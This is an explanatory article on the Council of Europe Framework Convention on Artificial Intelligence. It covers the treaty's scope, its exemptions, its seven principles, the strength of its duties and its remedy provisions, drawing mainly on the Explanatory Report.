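# The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence: Its Obligations, Its Principles and Its Explanatory Report

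## What the convention is and what it applies to

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is an international treaty about how states use and regulate AI. States that join it promise to keep activities involving AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, all of which its full title also names. The European Union can also join. The treaty comes from the Council of Europe (2024), which European governments founded in 1949 and which has 46 member states, according to the news agency Agence Europe. The Council is separate from the EU and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its treaties bind only the states that choose to accept them. As a framework convention, this treaty sets general duties and leaves much of the detail to national law and later instruments.

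In December 2021, a preparatory committee finished a paper on the possible elements of such a treaty. The Committee of Ministers, the Council's executive body, then instructed a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to write the treaty. Eleven states from outside the Council joined the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The European Commission represented the EU, and 68 people from civil society and industry took part as observers. These details come from the Explanatory Report, the article-by-article commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the convention. The negotiators appear in it as "the Drafters". The ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

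The convention has a fairly narrow aim, which is to apply states' existing obligations to AI. According to paragraphs 5 and 12 of the Explanatory Report, it does not regulate AI technology as such, and it does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. It also does not create new human rights (paragraph 13).

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Signing a treaty is a much weaker act than ratifying it. In its glossary of treaty terms, the Council of Europe describes signature as a statement of interest and of an intention to join. A signatory need not carry out the treaty, but it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not become a Party. Ratification is the state's definitive consent to be bound. A Party is a state, or the EU, that has given this consent and for which the treaty is in force. A signatory does not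 have to ratify. *Treaty-making in the Council of Europe*, a Council of Europe handbook from about 1999, notes that even a government that voted for the text in the Committee of Ministers has no duty to do so.

As of 26 November 2026, the convention had 21 signatories and two ratifications, and it was not in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories on 23 October 2026, with one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the October issue of the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The November issue lists no further action on the convention. Fifteen of the 20 signatory states are members of the Council of Europe. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States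 and Uruguay.

Article 30 requires five ratifications for the convention to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. The convention therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them by member states. Ratifications by Canada, Japan and Norway would not be enough, because only two of the five would then be by member states. Once the requirement is met, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the three months would end on 10 April and the convention would enter into force on 1 May. For a signatory that ratifies later, the same wait applies, counted from its own ratification.

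### How much weight the Explanatory Report carries

Much of what follows relies on the Explanatory Report, whose opening note states that it "does not constitute an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the convention, although it may help readers understand the provisions. The Council of Europe routinely includes this proviso in its explanatory reports. It reflects the principle that only whoever can modify or suppress a rule may interpret it authoritatively, which for a treaty means the Parties. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this principle in its 1923 Jaworzina opinion, which a Council of Europe paper on treaty interpretation quotes.

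A text that is not authoritative can still help in interpreting a treaty. The general rules of interpretation are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. Not every state has ratified it, but lawyers widely accept many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 31, reproduced in Villiger's *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2009), an interpreter must start in good faith from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Article 32 allows an interpreter to use "supplementary means", including the preparatory work, to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31. These means can settle the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

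The Council of Europe handbook places explanatory reports "at least" in this supplementary class, because the same committee negotiates the treaty and the report together. The history of these reports supports that classification. In 1965 the Council's Parliamentary Assembly asked for the preparatory papers to be published. The ministers refused because the experts' working documents were confidential, and instead offered a commentary that would not reveal what each delegation had wanted. An explanatory report therefore substitutes for the preparatory papers but leaves out the disagreements. Where a report is vague, the most likely reason may be that the negotiators did not agree.

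In practice the explanatory report cannot override clear words in the convention, but it is the best guide on points the convention does not address. For example, the convention relies on the term "public authority" without defining it, and the only definition is in paragraph 27 of the report.

### What counts as an AI system

Under Article 2, a machine-based system is an AI system if it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, for example, and the system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. The wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had revised its definition on 8 November 2023. The Explanatory Report says in paragraph 23 that the Drafters borrowed it because common terminology makes it easier for countries to apply different AI instruments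 coherently.

The important word is "infers". Suppose an engineer trains a program on ten years of a company's hiring records, and it scores new job applicants by patterns it found there, which nobody wrote down. That program is an AI system. Now suppose a personnel officer writes a program as a list of rules: two points for a degree, one for each year of experience, and rejection for anyone below five. This second program is the kind of simpler traditional software that paragraph 24 contrasts with AI systems, since it runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons". An applicant it rejects unfairly may have just as good a complaint, but will have to bring it under other law.

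The definition is harder to apply to mixed cases, such as when the officer keeps the points system but lets a statistical program choose the weights and the cut-off from past data. People no longer define the rules *solely*, which suggests that the convention covers the result, though one could object that the finished scorecard infers no more than the hand-written one did. National law can help clarify such cases, since paragraph 24 allows a Party to specify the definition further but not to narrow its scope. Article 2 says that systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness but sets no minimum for either, so a model that its developer freezes after training still counts.

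Article 3(1) limits the convention's scope to activities with "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", so not every system that meets the definition in Article 2 is covered. For example, a model that identifies lichens for a museum is an AI system under Article 2, but the convention probably imposes no duties on its use.

The activities in question are those "within the lifecycle" of a system. The convention does not list them. Paragraph 15 of the Explanatory Report gives eight examples:

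1. planning and design
2. data collection and processing
3. development, including building a model or fine-tuning an existing one
4. testing, verification and validation
5. supply, or making the system available for use
6. deployment
7. operation and monitoring
8. retirement

The Drafters deliberately left the list open because the stages depend on the technology and may change. The stages can also repeat, or start again after a substantial change to the system or its intended use. An activity counts as part of the lifecycle no matter who carries it out. This includes a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model to rank job applicants, and the employer that uses the fine-tuned model.

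### "Adopt or maintain" and "graduated and differentiated"

Article 1(2) governs how a Party carries out almost everything else in the Convention. It requires each Party to "adopt or maintain" appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures, so existing laws can satisfy a duty as well as new ones. The Explanatory Report interprets "measures" very broadly (paragraphs 20 and 21), including statutes, guidance, circulars, judicial case-law, industry agreements that support self-regulation, and "horizontal" laws on data protection or discrimination that apply whatever the technology. A state could therefore ratify the Convention without passing an AI statute.

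A Party could not simply assert that its existing law is good enough. Under paragraph 18, it should start by assessing the risks and potential impacts in a given context, including imbalances of power that could widen inequality. It decides only after this assessment whether to keep, improve or add to its measures (paragraph 19). It is hard to judge in advance how much this step will constrain Parties, and much will depend on how closely they read the reports that each must later submit.

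Measures must also be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A system that helps decide asylum claims calls for stricter measures than one that suggests library books. The Explanatory Report leaves the balancing of competing interests to each Party, which may take account of its national AI agenda and the particular features of the private sector, or of public work such as policing and border control (paragraph 17). Two Parties could therefore regulate the same tool quite differently without either being in breach.

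### Public authorities and private actors

The convention treats public and private users of AI differently. Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party must apply the convention to activities in the lifecycle of AI systems carried out by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. In paragraph 27 of the Explanatory Report, "public authority" covers every public-law body, from supranational to municipal, and any private person exercising official authority. Paragraph 28 deals with contractors and mentions private provision of public services and public procurement. If a city hires a firm to screen benefit claims with an AI system, the convention applies to the firm's work just as it would to the city's own.

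For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires a Party to "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. The Party may either apply Chapters II to VI, which hold the convention's principles and its main obligations, to these actors too, or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when signing or ratifying. According to paragraph 29 of the report, the obligation is binding under the second option too, and addressing a risk takes more than acknowledging it, but new legislation is not always necessary and voluntary measures can be enough.

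The Dutch database held three such declarations on 23 October 2026. Each could affect a private employer that uses an AI system to rank job applicants only indirectly, because the convention places its duties on the Party.

When Norway signed the convention in September 2024, it declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Once the convention is in force for Norway, Norwegian law must meet the same standards for an employer's AI tool as for a ministry's. Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it will instead take "other appropriate measures". The full declaration, reproduced on Overheid.nl, does not name any, so a Ukrainian job applicant cannot tell from it whether to expect a statute, official guidance or an industry code.

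In its hybrid declaration of May 2026, the EU says it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, but "through the implementation of" the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on AI systems, with other EU law contributing where relevant. The employer would therefore find its duties in the AI Act. The declaration refers to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. This wording fits the employer well enough, but it fits less well with the early stages of the lifecycle, such as design and data collection, which the AI Act would cover only as far as its own rules extend. If the AI Act lacked something that Chapters II to VI require, the EU would have to find it elsewhere in its law or fall short of its own declaration.

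A serious objection to the looser option is that it can hold public bodies and private companies to different standards for the same use of AI. In a Party that makes Ukraine's choice, a town hall and a bank could buy the same recruitment tool, but the town hall would have to meet every relevant duty in the convention, while the bank would have to do only what the state thought appropriate. A rejected applicant has the same interest in fair treatment at both. The standard reply is that a treaty open to states outside Europe needed this flexibility for them to join. The Explanatory Report points to the diversity of legal systems among the negotiating states (paragraph 16) and says that Parties choosing other measures are expected to develop their approach over time (paragraph 30).

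The record so far only modestly supports that reply. Five non-European states have signed, but none has ratified, and none had made a declaration by 23 October 2026. The only signatory on record by then as taking the looser option was a member of the Council. The text also does not guarantee that Parties will move in the direction the Drafters expect. Parties may amend their declarations at any time, and nothing in Article 3 stops a Party that applies Chapters II to VI from switching to "other appropriate measures". Whichever method it picks, though, a Party may not derogate from its existing international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

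### National security, defence and research

Article 3 also has three exemptions, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The exemption for national defence is the most direct. Under Article 3(4), defence matters "do not fall within the scope of this Convention", without conditions. The Drafters took the language from the Council's founding Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. They add in paragraph 36 of the Explanatory Report that other international law still covers military AI.

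Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, whether a state agency or a company carries them out. Such activities must still be consistent with applicable international law, including human rights law, and must respect the Party's democratic institutions and processes. Paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report explains that an interference with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and, as far as the Party's treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate.

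The same paragraph limits the exemption, which applies "only if and insofar" as the activity relates to national security. The convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers a dual-use system when someone intends it for another purpose. It therefore applies when police use face recognition to find burglars, but a Party need not apply it when its security service uses the same software to find foreign spies. Neither the convention nor the report defines national security, which weakens the limit because the government that wants the exemption is also the first to decide whether it applies. A human rights court may later disagree with that decision, but it would be applying a different treaty.

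The research exemption in Article 3(3) covers research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use". It does not apply if testing or similar activities have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A laboratory that tests a hiring model on invented applicants is exempt, but it probably loses the exemption if it tests the model on real applicants whose jobs depend on the result. Under paragraph 34 of the Explanatory Report, a system that emerges from research and goes into use should in principle comply with the convention, including in its design and development, so a developer that ignores the convention while building a system may have trouble later.

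The convention does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a model that its developer uses every day inside the company but never releases. The equally authentic French text (*rendus disponibles à l'utilisation*) is just as open. "Available" could mean that the system must be handed to somebody else, and the list of lifecycle stages gives this reading some support because it pairs making a system available with "supply". But Article 3(3) does not mention the public or the market, and a company's employees are users in any ordinary sense of the word. Exempting a powerful system for as long as it stayed in-house would also fit poorly with the aim, in Article 1, of keeping the whole lifecycle consistent with human rights.

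The exemption covers only "research and development activities", and a company that uses its unreleased model to rank its own job applicants is not doing research. A company that uses the model only to help build the next one is a harder case. That looks like research and development, and it would probably be exempt unless the work itself put somebody's rights at risk. The Parties may eventually settle the question, since Article 23 lets their Conference, the body of representatives that follows up the convention, make recommendations on interpretation. Even outside the exemption, a private developer's duties would depend on the declaration of the Party concerned.

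### Federal states and reservations

A reservation is a statement that excludes or modifies the legal effect of a treaty provision for the state making it. Article 34 permits only one, for federal states, which must make it when they sign or when they deposit their instrument of ratification or accession. Under Article 33, a federal state may reserve the right to take on obligations consistent with the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states. The convention must still apply to the central government. Where a matter belongs to constituent states that have no constitutional duty to legislate, the federal government must inform them of the provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act.

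If the United States ratified with this reservation, the convention would cover federal agencies. But if a state's welfare office used an AI system to cut benefits, and the matter fell under that state's authority, the federal government might only have to send the state a written recommendation. No signatory had made the reservation by 23 October 2026, according to Overheid.nl, but a signatory with a federal system can still make it when it ratifies.

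Under Article 32, states can also limit the territory to which the convention applies. Ukraine has used this to exclude the areas under Russian occupation until it regains control of them. Otherwise the ban on reservations is complete, so a Party cannot exclude a principle or procedural safeguard that it dislikes. For the private sector, however, a declaration under Article 3(1)(b) can achieve much the same result. A declaration is also more convenient, because a state can change it at any time but can make a reservation only on joining.

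## The general obligations and the seven principles

Chapter II of the convention contains two general obligations, one on human rights (Article 4) and one on democracy and the rule of law (Article 5). Chapter III adds seven principles in Articles 7 to 13. The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) gives each only a sentence or two, so most of the detail is in the Explanatory Report.

### Human rights (Article 4)

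Article 4 requires each Party to adopt or maintain measures to ensure that activities in the lifecycle of AI systems are consistent with the human rights obligations it already has under international law and its own domestic law. The Explanatory Report states in paragraph 13 that the drafters did not intend any provision to create new human rights or human rights obligations. The requirements of Article 4 therefore differ between Parties. Norway would have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights when its agencies use AI. Japan, which is not a party to that treaty, would look mainly to the United Nations treaties it has ratified.

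A Dutch scandal suggests what the convention adds to existing rights. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, describes an algorithm that the Dutch authorities used to predict fraud among families receiving childcare benefits. It discriminated by race, ethnic origin and citizenship, and the government resigned over it in 2021. The families already had a right not to be discriminated against, but those wrongly accused found it very hard to learn why the algorithm had classed them as fraudsters, let alone challenge the decision.

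The convention tries to make existing rights usable where AI is involved by giving states duties on transparency, documentation and risk management. The Explanatory Report calls some of these duties "specific new obligations" (paragraph 101), but the convention creates no new rights for individuals.

Under paragraph 41, Article 4 also requires each Party to take stock of its human rights law and institutions and make sure they are effective for AI. Existing law will sometimes be effective already, as in a Finnish case that Xenidis reports. A financial services company refused a customer online credit because of a scoring system that used gender, language, age and place of residence, and the national equality tribunal found direct discrimination under the law as it stood. Even in such cases, a treaty confirming that existing rules cover AI may help. The US Department of State called the convention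 a "powerful affirmation of the relevance of existing human rights obligations" (quoted in Rotenberg, 2025, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

Paragraph 38 describes the duty to bring domestic law into line with human rights treaties as "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". An obligation of means requires a proper effort, like a doctor's duty to treat a patient, while an obligation of result requires the outcome itself. A Party may choose between a statute, a regulator and court rulings, but if its law still lets a welfare office's AI system discriminate, having issued guidance is no defence. The difference is smaller in practice, because some human rights obligations themselves require only reasonable steps, especially where a private company does the harm.

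### References to domestic law (Articles 21 and 22)

Articles 4, 10 and 11 refer to domestic law as well as international law, but international law sets the minimum standard of protection. According to the Drafters, a Party with weak laws cannot comply with the convention simply by complying with those laws. Paragraph 40 of the Explanatory Report states that a reference to domestic law, in Article 4 or elsewhere, does not exempt a Party from its international obligations. Paragraph 126 adds that such references count only if domestic law gives a higher standard of protection than international law.

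Suppose a Party's treaties forbid discrimination against disabled job applicants, but its employment statute exempts small town councils. The Party cannot rely on the exemption when a small council's AI tool screens out disabled applicants. If the statute also forbids discrimination by postcode, which the treaties do not mention, Article 4 also covers that protection.

Two articles of the convention itself support this reading. Under Article 21, nobody may interpret the convention as limiting human rights that a Party's laws or other international agreements guarantee. Article 22 leaves each Party free to grant wider protection than the convention requires. A government can still repeal a strong national law, but it cannot cite the convention as justification.

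The protection has gaps. The minimum varies with the treaties each Party has joined, and the rule in paragraph 126 appears only in the Explanatory Report. That rule also does not fit every reference to domestic law. Under Article 6, each Party implements the seven principles "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system". Domestic law here determines the method of implementation, so asking whether it sets a higher standard makes little sense.

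### Democracy and the rule of law (Article 5)

Article 5(1) requires measures that "seek to ensure" that AI systems are not "used to undermine" democratic institutions and processes, whether by corrupting them, making them less independent or stopping them from working effectively. The article expressly includes the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. Article 5(2) requires measures that seek to protect democratic processes, including fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. The Explanatory Report acknowledges in paragraph 45 that "democratic institutions and processes" has no agreed definition. Paragraph 46 instead lists features that a Party may wish to protect, such as political pluralism, free and fair elections, and effective oversight of the executive.

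The words "used to undermine" in Article 5(1) suggest that somebody must intend the harm. The article easily covers a forged video of a candidate made to keep voters at home, but it is less clear whether it covers a social media algorithm that makes politics angrier only because angry posts hold people's attention. Article 5(2) has no such wording and probably does cover the algorithm, since the Explanatory Report raises concerns in paragraphs 43 and 44 about a fragmented public sphere and manipulative selection of content.

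Measures under Article 5 could include cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and steps against misinformation (paragraph 47). But according to paragraph 48, the article does not change existing standards on freedom of expression, including those for political advertising. A government therefore could not use it to justify censorship that its human rights obligations forbid.

Bergamini (2026), in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, proposes that states consider mandatory fact-checking and watermarking on social media platforms, neither of which Article 5 requires. A committee of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously adopted her draft resolution in May 2026. Mandatory fact-checking could itself conflict with freedom of expression.

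### Dignity and autonomy (Article 7)

Article 7 requires measures "to respect human dignity and individual autonomy". The Explanatory Report describes dignity as the inherent worth of each person (paragraph 54) and autonomy as the capacity to make one's own choices and live freely (paragraph 55). Under paragraph 53, AI activities should not dehumanise people or "reduce them to mere data points". A welfare office would do this if it cut a family's benefits because of a risk score and refused to hear about the family's circumstances.

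Paragraph 53 also warns against anthropomorphising AI systems (presenting them as human-like), but only when this is done "in a way which interferes with human dignity". There is no harm in a library giving its chatbot a cheerful name, but a company that programs a chatbot to tell lonely users it will suffer if they cancel their subscriptions would exploit the capacity for "imitation and manipulation" that led the Drafters to mention autonomy (paragraph 55).

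The Drafters do not suggest any specific measure under Article 7. The closest measure is in Article 15(2), on telling people that they are interacting with an AI system.

### Transparency and oversight (Article 8)

Each Party must ensure that "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks are in place. This duty is easier to meet than a duty to make every AI system transparent.

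The Explanatory Report distinguishes two aspects of transparency. Explainability is the ability to give an understandable explanation of why a system produced a particular output (paragraph 60). Interpretability is the ability to understand how the system reaches its outputs, including its internal workings (paragraph 61). When a bank's AI system refuses a loan, for example, the bank may be able to explain that low income and two missed payments counted against the applicant, but its engineers may still be unable to follow the calculation inside the model. This explanation is useful to the applicant but hard to check without some interpretability.

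Paragraph 60 of the Explanatory Report gives one practical measure, which is to list the factors a system takes into account. The Drafters also accept that even designers often cannot trace exactly how a system reached an output, so transparency is a matter of degree (paragraph 61). Parties must balance it against trade secrets, privacy, national security and other interests (paragraph 62). A company could not reasonably refuse to give any information by calling its model a trade secret, but it might be able to withhold the code.

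Article 8 also covers the identification of AI-generated content. Labelling puts a visible notice on an image, for example, while watermarking usually embeds a recognisable signature in it. Paragraph 59 mentions both, subject to their availability and "proven effectiveness", so neither is compulsory.

Paragraph 63 gives oversight a very broad meaning that includes laws, audits, codes of practice, regulators and education programmes. Paragraph 64 suggests protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. Paragraph 65 encourages human oversight and separates the general principle of oversight from the specific duty in Article 26 to have bodies that supervise compliance with the convention.

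### Accountability and responsibility (Article 9)

Several organisations may contribute to one AI decision. If a hiring tool discriminates, the employer may blame the firm that fine-tuned the model, which may blame the original developer. Article 9 requires measures to ensure that somebody is accountable and responsible when AI activities harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under paragraph 68 of the Explanatory Report, lines of responsibility should be clear, so that people can trace actions and decisions back to specific individuals or entities.

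The Explanatory Report leaves each Party to choose the legal means of ensuring accountability under Article 9. Paragraph 66 mentions civil and criminal liability, procedures for contesting public decisions, and specific duties for operators. A Party could, for instance, make an employer liable to a rejected job applicant and let the employer recover its losses from the AI system's developer. Article 9 does not require strict liability, under which a claimant need not prove fault. Accountability also requires those responsible for a system to consider its risks in advance and act to prevent them (paragraph 70).

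### Equality and non-discrimination (Articles 10, 17 and 18)

Article 10(1) requires measures "with a view to ensuring" that AI activities respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination. In paragraph 75, the Drafters list five sources of bias:

1. the conscious or unconscious stereotypes of developers
2. the model on which a system is built
3. the data, for example when training data under-represent a group
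4. use in the real world, including malicious use and errors that arise as a system keeps learning
5. automation and confirmation bias, when people trust a machine too readily or pick the outputs that support their own views

Paragraph 75(c) actually warns of training data that is "accurate or not sufficiently representative", presumably a misprint for "inaccurate".

The list is useful because a technical fix to the data would not solve the other problems. Bias can also arise without intent to discriminate. Xenidis describes a Dutch agency whose risk profile gave higher fraud scores to students with a non-European migration background. Staff then selected those students more often for home visits. The agency acknowledged the higher scores and the extra visits, which amounted to indirect discrimination.

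Article 10(2) goes further by committing each Party to measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities", so that outcomes are fair and just. For example, a recruitment tool that penalises every career gap applies the same rule to everybody but will disadvantage women if they more often stop work to care for children. Under paragraph 77, a Party should address structural and historical inequality as well as forbid unjustified differences in treatment. Xenidis reads this as a positive obligation, meaning a duty to act as well as to refrain from discriminating.

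It is uncertain how far a Party must go. Paragraph 77 limits the duty to what a Party's domestic and international human rights obligations permit, and according to paragraph 78, legal systems treat these issues differently. A Party whose constitution forbids quotas would not have to introduce them. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 126, since domestic law would reduce what the Party must do.

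The Council of Europe has since issued more detailed guidance in *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence*, which its Committee of Ministers adopted in March 2026. The non-binding recommendation covers discrimination by proxy, which occurs when a system relies on seemingly neutral information, such as a postcode, that correlates with a protected characteristic. It calls on member states to develop standards for discrimination audits and to consider letting equality bodies, the public institutions that help enforce discrimination law, test AI systems themselves.

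In September 2026, these bodies also received a practical method for investigating cases. According to the Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026), it helps them identify the systems involved, gather information, assess it legally and technically, and find possible remedies. Institutions from Belgium, Finland and Portugal worked on the project for two years. The method seems needed, since the equality committee of the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge".

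Article 17 also requires the Parties to implement the convention itself without discrimination on any ground. If a Party set up a complaints procedure for AI decisions but closed it to foreign residents without good reason, it could breach Article 17 even if the AI systems treated everyone equally.

Article 18 requires Parties to take "due account" of the specific needs and vulnerabilities of children and persons with disabilities. It refers to domestic law partly to accommodate states that have not ratified the United Nations conventions on these groups (Explanatory Report, paragraph 116). The United States has signed the Framework Convention but has ratified neither UN convention. The Explanatory Report mentions digital literacy training as a measure (paragraph 117) and draws attention to the use of AI in the sexual abuse of children (paragraph 118).

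### Privacy and personal data (Article 11)

Article 11 relies heavily on existing law. Parties must have measures that protect privacy rights and personal data, including through the domestic and international rules that already apply to them. These measures must also give individuals effective guarantees and safeguards. Paragraph 83 of the Explanatory Report cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the Council of Europe's own data protection treaty, Convention 108+. Such laws commonly give people a right to see and correct the data an organisation holds about them. A person whom an AI system has wrongly marked as a bad debtor could use this right to find the mistake.

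Most but not all of the negotiating states have dedicated privacy or data protection laws, according to paragraph 83 of the Explanatory Report. The Drafters consider that Article 11 obliges Parties to take measures to protect privacy (paragraph 82), but they did not want to require any particular regulatory measure (paragraph 81). A Party without a general data protection law could therefore rely on narrower laws, for example on health or credit records, but would have to show that together they protect privacy effectively.

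### Reliability (Article 12)

Article 12 requires each Party to take, "as appropriate", measures to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. These could include requirements on quality and security. Paragraph 85 of the Explanatory Report breaks reliability down into robustness, safety, security, accuracy and performance, which depend on good data and cybersecurity.

The Drafters expect technical standards to play a large role. A standard might specify how to test a medical AI system on patients from different age groups. An independent body could then check the system and certify the result, which is a form of assurance. Paragraph 86 adds that standards bodies should work transparently and inclusively. This is sensible, because a standard that only large developers helped to write might well suit them better than the people the systems affect.

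Article 12's aim of promoting trust in AI outputs is slightly odd, given the warning in paragraph 75 that people may trust machines too much. The Drafters seem aware of this, since paragraph 85 refers to "justified public trust". A Party would follow Article 12 better by publishing a system's error rates than by running a campaign to reassure the public.

### Safe innovation (Article 13)

Article 13 calls on Parties to enable "controlled environments" in which developers can build and test AI systems under the authorities' supervision. The main example in paragraph 92 is the regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a hospital and a software company might test a diagnostic system on a limited number of patients while a regulator watches the results and advises on the law. Another option is a no-action letter, in which a regulator sets out when it will not take enforcement action.

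The Drafters argue that some risks can only be dealt with effectively at the design stage (paragraph 90), and that sandboxes help regulators learn and help small companies comply (paragraph 93). But a regulator that helps to develop a product in a sandbox may become reluctant to criticise it. Paragraph 92 requires sandboxes to avoid adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves the details to each Party.

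### How strong the duties are

The wording of these articles varies in strength.

| Wording | Article | What a Party must do |
|---|---|---|
| "measures to ensure" | 4, 8, 9, 11 | Take measures that secure the result |
| "measures to respect" | 7 | Take measures that respect dignity and autonomy |
| "with a view to ensuring" | 10(1) | Take measures aimed at the result |
| "seek to ensure", "seek to protect" | 5(1), 5(2) | Take measures aimed at the result |
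| "aimed at overcoming" | 10(2) | Take measures aimed at reducing inequality |
| "as appropriate, measures to promote" | 12 | Encourage reliability where appropriate |
| "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | 13 | Consider an invitation, with no firm duty to act |

Articles 5 and 10 require each Party to adopt or maintain measures, despite their softer wording. The wording matters more when reasonable measures fail, because a Party would then have a better defence under Article 5 than under Article 9.

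Not every difference in wording is significant. The French text uses the same phrase, *visant à garantir*, in Articles 5(1) and 10(1), so "seek to ensure" and "with a view to ensuring" presumably mean the same thing. The softer wording on discrimination also matters less than it appears, because freedom from discrimination is a human right and Article 4 already requires measures to ensure consistency with human rights obligations.

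### Whether the principles are too general to enforce

One could object that these principles are too general to enforce. It is hard to say in advance how much transparency is "adequate" under Article 8, and a Party could defend almost any measure as respecting dignity under Article 7. In paragraph 49 of the Explanatory Report, the Drafters reply that they deliberately kept the principles general so that Parties could apply them flexibly in "rapidly changing contexts".

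The reply is convincing on technical matters. A particular watermark prescribed by Article 8 in 2024 could have become obsolete before the convention entered into force. General words can also acquire precise meaning over time. The right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights is hardly more specific, yet judges at that treaty's court have built a detailed body of law on it. But the AI convention has no court. Its Conference of the Parties can only recommend interpretations, which Parties should take into account in good faith but need not follow (paragraph 132). Much will depend on national courts and regulators, and Rotenberg names implementation and enforcement among the next critical steps.

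The reply is much weaker on matters of procedure. Xenidis points out that the convention omits many detailed recommendations that the Parliamentary Assembly made in 2020, including a public register of the authorities' AI systems, notice to parliament before deployment, and protection for victims of discrimination from a disproportionate burden of proof. None of these depends much on how the technology develops. A register, for example, works the same way for simple statistical models and the latest chatbots. Disagreement among the negotiating states is a likelier explanation for the omissions, and the Drafters cite differences between legal systems to explain the flexibility of Articles 10 and 13 (paragraphs 78 and 92).

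The preamble allows further instruments to supplement the convention, and the Council of Europe's 2026 recommendation fills some of the gaps. The recommendation asks states to maintain, or consider maintaining, public registries of AI systems with a significant impact on human rights, and to apply, or consider applying, rules that shift the burden of proof. However, it addresses only the Council's member states, so it would not cover Canada or Japan even if they ratified the convention.

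At present, the principles are probably enforceable only against clear failures. A Party with no transparency requirements for AI would plainly breach Article 8, but one with weak requirements could argue that they were adequate for the risks.

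## Remedies, procedural safeguards and supervision

The convention's principles do little for people who never find out that an AI system affected them. The Explanatory Report describes two obstacles in paragraphs 96 and 97. AI systems are often complex and opaque, so the organisation that runs one knows far more about it than the people it affects. Those people may not know they were harmed or, like the families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, may lack the information to do anything about it.

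Articles 14 and 15 of the Council of Europe convention address the lack of information fairly well, but they do much less for people who do not know that an AI system was involved.

### Remedies (Article 14)

Article 14(1) requires each Party to adopt or maintain measures to ensure "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations that result from AI activities. Under paragraph 98 of the Explanatory Report, an effective remedy can directly put the situation right, and an accessible one comes with enough procedural safeguards to be meaningful to the person concerned. For example, a tribunal that can restore a wrongly stopped pension offers an effective remedy, but the remedy is not accessible if few pensioners can pay the tribunal's fee.

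Article 14(1) requires a Party to provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", and in a way consistent with its legal system. It therefore creates no new right to a remedy, but relies on duties the Party already has under other treaties, such as Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights or Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. This limit excludes few countries, since more than 170 states have ratified the Covenant, but it excludes complaints that involve no human right.

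Most of what is new is in Article 14(2), which requires three supporting measures:

1. Each Party must ensure that somebody documents relevant information about AI systems with the potential to significantly affect human rights, and about their use. Bodies authorised to see this information must receive it, and so must affected people "where appropriate and applicable".
2. The information must be sufficient for affected people to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed. Where relevant and appropriate, it must also let them contest the use of the system itself.
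3. The people concerned must have an effective possibility of complaining to the competent authorities.

Contesting a decision is easier than contesting the use of a system. A pensioner who says the system used the wrong income figure needs to see her own data. If she says nobody should use the system for pensions because it treats immigrants worse, she needs evidence about thousands of other people.

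Paragraph 99 adds that the information must be clear and meaningful, and that people must be able to use it in proceedings. The paragraph also allows exceptions for public order, security and other important public interests, as far as human rights law permits.

Public interest organisations may also bring complaints where domestic law allows it (paragraph 100). The same paragraph allows complaints to the oversight bodies "referred to in Article 25", but that article covers international co-operation, and the Drafters evidently meant Article 26. The error is probably left over from an earlier draft. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which traces the published drafts, cites the July 2023 oversight provision as Article 25.

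### The two thresholds

The duty to document covers only systems that could "significantly affect" human rights, and Article 15(1) has a nearly identical condition. The duty to give people enough information to contest a decision applies only if the system made the decision or "substantially informed" it.

Under paragraph 101 of the Explanatory Report, it is up to each Party to examine whether a given system has a significant effect, in view of its human rights law and the context. Paragraph 102 also lets each Party define "substantially informed", as long as the definition is consistent with human rights law.

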